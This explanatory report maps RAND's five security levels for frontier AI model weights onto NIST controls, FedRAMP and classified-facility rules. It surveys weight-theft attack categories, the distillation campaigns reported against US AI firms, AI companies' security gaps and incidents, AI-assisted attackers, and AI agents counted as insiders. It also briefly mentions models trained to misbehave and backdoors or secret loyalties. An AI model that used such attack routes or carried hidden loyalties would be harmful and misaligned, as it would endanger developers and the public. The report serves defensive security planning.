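# How university, government and classified computing facilities compare with the security levels proposed for frontier AI model weights

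## What are the security levels for model weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A large language model has billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters, usage rules or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, proposed five security levels for protecting them. These range from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale is now widely used to describe how well an AI company protects its models.

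### Why stolen weights matter

RAND singled out the weights because they hold the results of everything that makes it expensive to develop a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival reproducing such a model from scratch would need that computing power, the training data and the developer's improvements in method. A thief who copies the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

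The weights are also easier to defend than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. But the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, and few people who work with them need to read the whole file. Even so, by 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the leading models at the time had leaked irreversibly. The levels concern only models that their owners mean to keep closed, because there is no point in guarding particular copies of weights that the developer has published.

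The most sensitive weights may belong to models the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists kinds of models that developers keep for internal use, including versions without safety guardrails and versions that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. According to the commentary, theft of a highly capable model could speed up cyberattacks or contribute to a novel pandemic.

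Distillation can achieve a similar result without theft of the weights. A company collects a rival model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Because distillation does not move the weights, a better-guarded data centre would do nothing to prevent it. RAND counts distillation among the attacks a developer has to consider, but most of its measures are meant to stop someone taking the weights file.

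### Facilities that already guard data

Universities and governments ran large computers holding valuable data long before frontier models existed. Their practices give some idea of how far existing security goes towards meeting the five levels.

A university supercomputing centre runs a large shared machine, and much of its purpose is to give researchers easy access. The researchers, often from many institutions, log in remotely and run programs they have written. Some universities also maintain a controlled enclave, a separate part of their computing systems that meets NIST SP 800-171, the US government's requirements for protecting its sensitive but unclassified data on non-government systems.

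A FISMA-moderate system is a US federal information system whose compromise would do serious but not severe harm. FISMA is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the risk. Government research computers can be FISMA-moderate, in which case they must meet a fixed set of security requirements before an official authorises them to operate.

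A classified facility is a site and network that the government has accredited to hold secrets under national security rules. Everyone who works there unescorted needs a clearance, and the building has to meet a construction standard. For the most sensitive intelligence material, the United States uses rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which follow the directive ICD 705.

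### Controls, baselines and overlays

American government security is based on a catalogue of safeguards, Special Publication 800-53 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each numbered entry, called a control, describes one safeguard. AC-2, for example, covers managing user accounts. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to repeat a check or which locations to cover.

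Each system needs only some of the controls in the catalogue. An agency first rates the system's impact level as low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a breach would do. NIST has drawn up a baseline for each level, which is the set of controls that such a system starts with. An overlay then adjusts a baseline for one kind of system, such as a supercomputer, by adding or dropping controls, filling in blanks or explaining how a control applies. NIST (2026) is preparing overlays of this kind for AI. In its January outline for predictive AI, NIST assumes that the owner has already rated the system as moderate-impact and put the moderate baseline in place.

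An impact level describes the damage if protection fails, while a security level describes the attacker that the protection should stop. A system can therefore satisfy every control in its baseline without anyone having assessed whether a foreign intelligence service could break in.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND used published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in the national security part of government, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

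RAND began by sorting hostile operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access. Because the categories describe operations rather than organisations, a leading intelligence agency's routine operation counts as OC4, but an operation in which it devotes its full resources to a single target counts as OC5. Each category includes all the abilities of those below it.

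Next came the ways of stealing weights. RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It admitted a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. The list runs well beyond hacking:

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the owner has not updated; exploiting flaws unknown to the vendor |
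| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation; tampering with machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing into an isolated network; reading emanations |
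| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment or outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a candidate in a job |

RAND then scored every vector for every attacker category, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely it is that a single operation in that category could carry out the attack and get closer to the weights. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with commercially available protection, and considered whether the attacker would think the attack worth its cost and risk. If an attacker category makes many attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation indicates.

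The experts gave estimates, reviewed draft scores, objected to some of them and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore presents the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not as mathematical averages. It also discarded expert opinions that an attack was infeasible for a group that had demonstrably carried it out.

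A defence against a given attack first appears at the lowest security level whose corresponding attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can ignore them if it is worried only about criminals and not about states. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts, because measures interact and because some defences, such as redundancy, are not tied to any single attack.

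The whole scale therefore rests on expert judgement, which is less certain at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion and weaker attackers, but disagreed about physical attacks, bribery, the supply chain and what states can do. Opinions varied especially on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or electromagnetic leakage, and on whether attackers have ready access to large stocks of zero-days, flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered or dealt with. RAND thinks its assessments may well be too low. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never come to light, so a count of detected attacks would miss them.

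The analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights in secret. Protecting the weights is harder than the levels suggest for a company whose own government is willing to use its powers against firms in its territory.

### From SL1 to SL5

RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing what it estimates to be the minimum security measures. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3. They cover five settings: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. A facility that only trains models has fewer of these settings to secure than a company with millions of customers.

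SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, as well as experienced hackers who use the same attack on everyone. The benchmark includes multifactor authentication, a record of who has accessed sensitive assets, data centres protected physically as well as a commercial cloud provider's, and basic security training for new employees. Any modern platform provides much of this. RAND advises organisations at this stage to buy standard products, since tools they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them.

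SL2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or have no particular interest in the victim. The organisation keeps the weights only on servers and never on local devices, holds all encryption keys in a key management system, logs every sensitive interaction and submits to outside security reviews. The threat model excludes insiders, so a company can reach SL2 while remaining open to theft by its own staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

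SL3 is the first level meant to defend against insiders, cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial spies. RAND grouped these attackers together because robust defence against each costs about the same, and the benchmark combines the measures needed for all of them. Authorised users can access the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions are subject to rules such as multiparty authorisation, which requires approval from at least two people. The organisation runs an insider threat programme and implements NIST SP 800-171 (the security requirements that also govern a university's controlled enclave) or an equivalent. The overall aim is to reduce the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could try to get in.

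SL4 corresponds to OC4, the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred of these operations a year. At this level, RAND does not rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the limit on how fast data can leave the weight store must be enforced in hardware. Where available, confidential computing protects the weights in use by keeping data encrypted and isolated even while a processor works on it. The system must also comply with FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services. These requirements reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than those at lower levels.

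SL5 is meant to protect against the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most. The weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. The organisation supervises everyone who enters and formally verifies key hardware components, proving mathematically that their designs behave as specified. Protection must be equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. That is one requirement in a long list, which also includes everything from the four lower levels, so accreditation for classified information does not by itself amount to SL5.

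The benchmarks also specify independent security layers, starting with two at SL3 and rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker who gets through one layer still faces the others intact. Even at SL3, the defender must assume that the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company, a zero-day, or more hours studying the system than its own developers have spent. The number of layers doubles at each level because a state attacker may have many zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

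The higher levels also come with weaker assurances. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

### What the benchmarks are good for

RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are a starting point that RAND expected to correct over time, and security teams may reach the same protection by somewhat different means. One missing item does not prove that a system falls short, but a consistent pattern of missing items is better evidence. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because different categories of attack are often separate ways to reach the same file. For example, a company with excellent network security can still lose the weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten backup.

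In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and several SL5 measures still had to be developed. RAND listed only measures that needed no novel research, but thought that implementing them all would probably require help from the national security community.

Its experts disagreed most about this upper end. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They overwhelmingly agreed on the value of sound basic infrastructure and on confidential computing as the next strategic step, though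 that technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. A facility's distance from SL2 can therefore be stated with some confidence, but its distance from SL5 depends a good deal on which expert's list of requirements is used.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND recommended that organisations implement one level properly before starting on the next, except for measures that take years to put in place. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and AI industry figures, has built its work around that exception. It formed in March 2025 with a technical track of about a hundred people from AI companies, government and data centre operators. In March 2026 it released version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The group wants companies to be able to switch to that level within six months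 of deciding to, but does not expect them to operate at it all the time from then on.

The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, with 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and because an overlay shows only what is new. For example, NIST's control on access vestibules, the double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, leaves the locations blank. The overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the areas that hold SL5-protected information, and adds guidance on sensors and authentication.

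Version 0.1 deliberately covers only what an organisation must plan years ahead: constructing buildings, procuring hardware and developing a vetted workforce. A company cannot add shielding to a finished data centre at short notice or influence a chip design that the manufacturer has already settled. Most of the controls in existing high-security baselines will also apply at SL5, so a control missing from the present overlay may still be required. Later versions are to map these controls, starting from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information up to Secret.

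The standard also covers more than RAND's work, which dealt with the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues add research secrets, the data that goes into models and their outputs, and they guard against tampering and disruption as well as copying. Their main case is a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal work than for sale. They assume an opponent equivalent to a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, also uses SL4 and SL5 as grades of protection against tampering.

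The Task Force lists some of the hardest problems as still open. It does not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, or whether encrypted links between distant data centres can withstand attacks by a state. If such links cannot be secured, companies would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training a single model across several locations. These are gaps in knowledge more than in effort, and they suggest that SL5 was still some way off in early 2026.

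### Where frontier developers stand

Published estimates from 2026 put the leading AI companies at about SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates them as broadly equivalent to SL3, with a few measures from higher levels. For example, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits the bandwidth of outgoing data, but it enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

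In December the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, since much of what separates one level from the next cannot be seen from outside.

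Anthropic's own account supports a similar conclusion, however. According to Faisal, the company said in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Protection against such states distinguishes SL4 and SL5 from the lower levels, so the admission rules out both. It is unclear whether the company fully meets RAND's SL3, because that level also covers insiders and it is debatable which insiders count as "sophisticated".

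Incidents during the year are also evidence against a generous reading. In April a contractor's access allowed an unauthorised group to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its restricted release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as the most significant of several lapses. It is relevant to SL3, at which a company's suppliers should be about as secure as the company itself, although using a model is not the same as holding its weights. In September CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from a small Indian firm had broken into OpenAI.

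SL3 is therefore a generous estimate of current practice at the companies that train the models, and a facility at that level would guard weights about as well as they do. Rosen said that to go higher, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such steps could slow the development of new models. Classified facilities already accept similar inconvenience from isolated networks and restricted access.

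## How can government control lists be matched to the levels, and what does a match prove?

Universities and government agencies report which government standards their computers meet rather than rating them from SL1 to SL5, so anyone comparing them with AI companies has to match those standards to the levels. RAND cites a government standard at each of the top three levels, which provides a starting point. For everything else, an assessor has to pair individual safeguards and judge whether they are equivalent.

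### Government standards at SL3, SL4 and SL5

At SL3, an organisation implements NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. Universities use this standard in their controlled enclaves. It is a shortened form of the moderate baseline in SP 800-53, limited mainly to requirements that protect confidentiality. That focus suits model weights because RAND's levels concern theft, not disruption.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's scheme for checking that its contractors protect sensitive but unclassified data. The department designed the top tier, Level 3, to protect against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers who may stay inside a network for years. In 2024 the department was still working out the Level 3 requirements, and RAND included them in SL3 as a future measure. RAND expected them to help against persistent attackers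 other than states, which is less than the department intended, because many advanced persistent threats are state operations.

SL4 requires controls equivalent to those of FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing, authorising and continuously monitoring cloud services. Its High tier takes the high baseline from SP 800-53 and adds controls and settings for the cloud. A company can meet the SL4 benchmark without FedRAMP certification if it has the controls.

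At SL5, any system that holds or can access the weights needs the equivalent of the protection given to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the government's most tightly restricted intelligence material. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because RAND refers readers to the published specifications for building SCIFs but advises them to consult the government for the full requirements. SL5 again does not require accreditation. According to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, classified systems fall outside FISMA, and a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, guides their owners in rating them and selecting controls. The controls come from the same SP 800-53 catalogue.

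Each of these standards is a small part of the level that cites it. The SL3 benchmark adds about 40 measures to those of SL1 and SL2, and only two of them refer to SP 800-171 and CMMC. SL4 adds about 40 more, one of which is FedRAMP High. SL5 adds 17, one of which is TS/SCI protection. Many of the other measures deal specifically with model weights. For example, SL5 limits the data leaving an organisation's isolated network to a total of 50 gigabytes a month across all routes.

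Meeting the cited standard, or an equivalent, is therefore necessary to reach a level but not sufficient. There is also some direct evidence that government-grade protection can fail. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Some SP 800-171 requirements have parallels in the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks, and RAND considers those measures necessary even against weaker attackers. A university that lacks them may therefore fall short of SL1 or SL2, as well as SL3.

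### What the baselines leave out

NIST designed its baselines for networked, general-purpose systems with many users. It says the baselines do not address insider threats, advanced persistent threats, classified information, data that needs special protection by law or policy, or connections between systems in different security domains. An organisation to which any of these apply will probably need additional controls.

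The threat model first includes insiders at SL3 and leading state hackers at SL4. All three baselines, including the high one, set aside both threats. Meeting a baseline alone is therefore no reason to assume that a system reaches SL3, though some of the controls will help. For instance, all three baselines include training staff to recognise insider threats.

Matching is also difficult because a system's impact level reflects more than confidentiality. Agencies separately rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (unauthorised changes) and availability (outages), and the highest rating determines the impact level of the whole system. A research supercomputer could therefore count as moderate because an outage would be serious, even if little of its data is confidential.

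In that case, NIST allows the owner to drop some controls that protect only confidentiality if a risk assessment supports the decision. These controls include those on storing and transporting disks and tapes and on physical access to transmission lines. Two systems with the same moderate rating can therefore differ in how well they prevent someone from physically removing data. An assessor concerned with model weights needs to know both the confidentiality rating and the overall rating.

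### Pairing the measures with controls

RAND labels its measures with broad headings from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not with control numbers from NIST's SP 800-53, so matching the measures to controls takes judgement. The table matches twelve measures relevant to weight theft and lists the baselines that NIST assigns to each control. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a basic control. For example, AC-3 covers enforcing access rules in general, and AC-3(2) adds approval by two people.

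| Measure in the benchmarks | First level | Closest control in SP 800-53 | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | SL1 | IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), multifactor authentication | Low, moderate, high |
| Record of visitors to the data centre | SL2 | PE-8, visitor access records | Low, moderate, high |
| Attempted break-in by an outside testing firm | SL2 | CA-8(1), independent penetration testing | High |
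| Approval by several people before anyone copies the full weights | SL3 | AC-3(2), dual authorisation | None |
| Approval by two people for changes to sensitive code | SL3 | CM-5(4), dual authorisation for changes | None |
| Automatic detection of unusual activity | SL3 | AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use | High |
| Insider threat programme | SL3 | PM-12, insider threat programme | Outside the baselines; applies to the whole organisation |
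| Simulated attacks by an elite team | SL3 | CA-8(2), red team exercises | None |
| Only approved programs can run | SL4 | CM-7(5), allowlisting | Moderate, high |
| Logs that hardware protects from editing | SL4 | AU-9(1), write-once media | None |
| Guards on all access routes at all times | SL4 | PE-3(3), continuous guards | None |
| Protection against emanations (signals that leak from equipment) | SL4, stricter at SL5 | PE-19, information leakage | None |

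Nine of these twelve measures first appear at SL3 or above, and seven of those nine are not in any baseline, even the high one, which contains 370 controls by the count in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. The twelve measures are not a random sample, so the proportion can't be generalized to the benchmarks as a whole. But it suggests that a baseline is a poor guide to the protections that matter most for weights.

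A facility may still have a control that no baseline includes, because NIST expects organisations to add controls where their risks call for them. PM-12 belongs to a group of controls that an organisation adopts for the whole organisation, whatever the impact level of any one system, so its absence from the baselines does not mean NIST considers it optional or advanced.

The baselines also do not add measures in the same order as the security levels. An outside penetration test is an SL2 measure, but only the high baseline includes one. Allowlisting is an SL4 measure, but the moderate baseline already includes it. Such mismatches are expected because the baselines are based on potential harm and the security levels on the type of attacker.

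Requirements with closely matching wording can differ in strictness. SL4 requires a thorough security review of each program before approval, with exceptions only for important business needs. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail such a review because they depend on so much outside code. A moderate system can satisfy CM-7(5) with a far less demanding list of approved programs. PE-19 covers emanations in a single control, but the levels treat them in stages. SL4 mostly concerns placement, such as keeping equipment away from windows and untrusted devices, while SL5 calls for protection comparable to a SCIF's.

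### One match, step by step

Dual authorisation shows how much work a single row involves, starting with establishing what the measure requires. At SL3, several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, for example when the company sets up a new data centre. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the organisation keeps a record. In its rule on sensitive code, RAND also requires that nobody can bypass the second person, whether by forcing a change through or by opening the files directly instead of using the standard tools.

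The closest control is AC-3(2). As reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, it requires dual authorisation for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation defines. The accompanying guidance describes this as protection against insiders and recommends that organisations consider rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion.

Next, the assessor checks which baselines include the control. AC-3(2) is in none of the three baselines, so a system's rating does not show whether the facility has it. The assessor can find this in the system security plan, where an organisation documents the controls it has chosen and its reasons for dropping any from the baseline.

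If the plan includes AC-3(2), the assessor must check which actions the facility wrote into the control's blank. If it wrote "deleting backups", two people must agree before anyone deletes a backup, but one person can still copy the weights. The entry matches the SL3 measure only if it covers making a full copy of the weights.

The remaining check takes place on the running system, where an assessor might try to read the weights directly from storage using a single administrator's account. If this works, the facility has documented the control, but one person can still take the file. If it fails and the assessor finds no other bypass, the facility has matched one of about 40 measures that SL3 adds. Other SL3 measures would still have to limit who can reach the weights and what they can do with them.

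### Values that the organisation sets itself

Many controls have blanks of this kind, and the values can make the difference between one security level and another. NIST lets organisations choose the values unless a law, policy or standard prescribes them. RAND, by contrast, gives examples or minimum values for several settings and tightens them from level to level:

| Setting | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
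|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for software updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days on personal devices, 21 days on production systems | 2 and 7 days for critical security updates | No new value |
| Password strength | Often 8 characters | At least 60 bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability) | No new value | At least 128 bits, randomly generated |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | A qualified team on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 people |
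| Zero trust maturity | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal |

Under zero trust, every user and device must prove its identity for each request, even from inside the network. The four grades come from a model published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

A facility that installs updates within 30 days and one that installs them within two days can both report having a control on timely updates. On this point, the slower facility would barely meet SL1, while the other would meet SL3. A comparison that uses only control numbers would treat them as equal. Overlays reduce this problem when they set the time limit for every facility that uses them, and NIST encourages cooperating organisations to agree on common values. Otherwise, an outsider needs the facility's security plan to find the limit, and facilities rarely publish these plans.

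NIST also lets an organisation replace a control that is impractical or too expensive with a compensating control that gives comparable protection. For example, a small organisation that cannot divide sensitive duties among several people may use more frequent audits or stricter personnel checks instead. This is reasonable for many kinds of data but less convincing for model weights, because an audit may reveal a theft only after the thief has a permanent copy.

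NIST recognises that checking controls one at a time has limits, so it suggests grouping them into capabilities, such as secure remote login, and assessing whether each group achieves its purpose. For weights, one capability would be keeping the file inside the facility. The relevant controls might include SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), SI-4(18) on analysing traffic for covert exfiltration, and dual authorisation for copying. An assessor could then ask whether the weights can get out at all, which is more informative than counting the controls that passed.

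But this approach can be more lenient than RAND's. NIST notes that a control may fail without affecting the capability, since other controls may make up for it. RAND wants security teams to test each independent layer as though all the others had failed, and to treat the loss of one layer as a failure of the whole system. A facility could therefore pass a capability-based assessment and still fail RAND's test for SL3.

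### Weights and checkpoints as assets

Even a well-chosen control is of little use if the operator applies it to the wrong data. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines whether SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001 and other widely used standards suit data centres that train frontier models. It finds that these standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain essential there.

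One of the most important gaps is that the standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. Training software saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Anyone who steals a late checkpoint has something close to the finished weights.

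The omission matters because an agency chooses its baseline by first judging how sensitive its data is. An operator who regards checkpoints as ordinary backups will probably apply the controls for backups, which deal mainly with restoring data after a failure. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the software has to save its progress often and there may be a great many checkpoints. A facility could secure the final weights but leave months of checkpoints on less secure storage, which RAND lists as an attack route.

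The Foundation for American Innovation also found that some controls cannot be applied inside a training cluster. Standard network security relies on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves a data centre. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data also pass between machines, and the networks that link AI chips lack points at which to inspect it. An operator may therefore have a traffic-monitoring control in place at the edge of the system but not inside it.

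As an interim solution, the think tank recommends starting from the high baseline and writing an overlay that specifies where AI hardware needs different or additional controls. The SL5 Task Force also chose an overlay for its standard. The think tank's analysis covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant, so not all of it applies to a university supercomputer shared by hundreds of research groups. The point about checkpoints still applies, because any facility that trains a model has to save them.

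### What the NIST draft on AI data centres covers

A more suitable government standard is not close to ready. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson published a NIST draft, SP 800-239, as groundwork for future guidelines on AI data centres, with comments open until 25 September. They compare these data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already has a threat analysis and an overlay. Both have the same four zones: an access zone where users connect, a management zone for administrators, a computing zone and a data storage zone.

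A paper from NIST, which writes the SP 800-53 catalogue, concludes that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. It also says that categorising the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and model weights is very important, but does not propose the categories. This supports the think tank's finding. For now, an assessor who uses SP 800-53 for weights has to decide what the controls should protect.

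Even the final version of the draft will not settle the matter, because Guo and Tomlinson limit it to the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. They describe tampered hardware and dishonest employees as threats, but their recommendations are general, such as better logging, confidential computing and human approval for critical actions, and include no control numbers or required values. A facility that followed all of them would address only part of what RAND requires at the upper levels, where much depends on people, suppliers and buildings.

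### Disagreement among RAND's experts

An assessor could match every measure correctly and still not know how secure a facility is, because the benchmarks are open to dispute. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted the whole benchmark slightly stricter or slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

They disagree more deeply about SL4 and SL5, where some think SL3 is already enough and others think no set of measures is, so they would interpret the same match very differently. If SL3 is enough, the shielded rooms and isolated networks of a classified facility add inconvenience but little security. If no measures are enough, a facility could have every SL5 measure and still be vulnerable to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. RAND's benchmarks fall between these two views, and there is no public record of attacks on SL5 systems to test that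 position against, because nobody has built such a system.

The experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security. They disagreed heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave a system that holds the weights. Supporters considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while critics considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The SL3 benchmark also includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake weights file that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, even though many experts believe they do not work.

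Scoring a facility by the share of measures it has would therefore be a mistake, because one with 35 of the 40 measures that SL3 adds may be less secure than one with 30, depending on which are missing. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly hinder productivity and collaboration. Universities, which depend on open collaboration, would find them especially hard to adopt.

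### AI-assisted attackers

RAND based the levels on what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that this might change substantially. AI is now one of the main reasons to expect that. According to Guo and Tomlinson, AI makes attacks cheaper, lets less skilled people carry them out and speeds up the development of attacks on unknown flaws. AI agents can also run attacks without human direction. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, though AI cannot account for the earlier part of that decline.

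RAND assigns each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. If AI tools let a criminal gang carry out an attack that RAND thought feasible only for states, the defence against it would move down to SL3. A facility that matched SL3 in 2024 without that defence would no longer match it, even though the facility had not changed.

The attacker categories may also become harder to apply. RAND's single scale works best when attackers' money, staff and skill rise together, but AI can give a small group skills that once required a large organisation. The researchers who used an Anthropic model in September 2026 to break into OpenAI, a company at roughly SL3, would rank low on the scale by size and budget. The break-in is evidence that a group's size has become a less reliable sign of what it can do. It does not show that the researchers could have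 reached the weights, and companies suffered serious breaches long before such tools existed.

Individual values may go out of date sooner than the levels as a whole. SL3 allows seven days to install a critical update on a production system, which is less safe if attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within a day or two. SL3 also requires two independent layers, on the assumption that attackers at that level only occasionally have access to zero-days. If AI makes zero-days plentiful, two layers may be too few.

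AI systems may also become insiders. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders because they can act inside a data centre with their own access. RAND recommends background checks and security training for employees, but these have no obvious equivalent for software agents.

Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so it is unclear how far the levels have shifted overall. A rating still needs a date, because meeting the 2024 benchmark for SL3 shows which measures a facility has but doesn't show that they still stop OC3 attackers.

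### Why a common scale is still useful

An alternative to a fixed list is to let each facility assess its own risks, and general security frameworks have moved in that direction in recent years. RAND objects that organisations without a common reference point can reach very different ideas of what robust security requires. That may be acceptable when a company would suffer the consequences of its own mistakes, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm many other people. RAND also acknowledges that a fixed list can distract a security team from its organisation's particular needs.

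A fixed list is most useful for finding what is missing. A match can be misleading because the facility may have chosen a weak value, overlooked its checkpoints or faced a more capable attacker than RAND assumed. A gap is easier to interpret if the assessor checks whether the facility achieves the same result in another way. For example, an isolated network with no usable ports might make up for a missing limit on outgoing data.

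The comparison can therefore show that a facility falls short of a level with more confidence than it can show that the facility has reached it. The weakest area usually limits the facility's level, since a thief needs only one way to the weights. A system that meets only the moderate baseline is not required to have a penetration test, which is an SL2 measure, or to have two people approve a copy, which is an SL3 measure. Its operator would have to explain what prevents a single administrator from copying the weights, even though they might reasonably argue that RAND set the levels in the wrong place.

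## Which controls do university computing centres hold?

A university's controlled enclave and its open cluster for general research follow different rules, so they need separate ratings. A researcher training a model would normally use the open cluster, because weights have to go into an enclave only if a contract or law covers them.

### From login to stored file

*High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens in each of the four zones of a supercomputer. The guide covers supercomputers in general, but three of its 14 authors work at universities and its description fits a typical campus cluster.

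A user first connects to a login node in the access zone, the only zone that connects directly to outside networks. Attackers therefore guess passwords and try to hijack sessions there, and Guo and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication. Login nodes work much like business servers, so ordinary security products can protect them. But many people share each login node, and users can see the commands others type and the jobs they submit.

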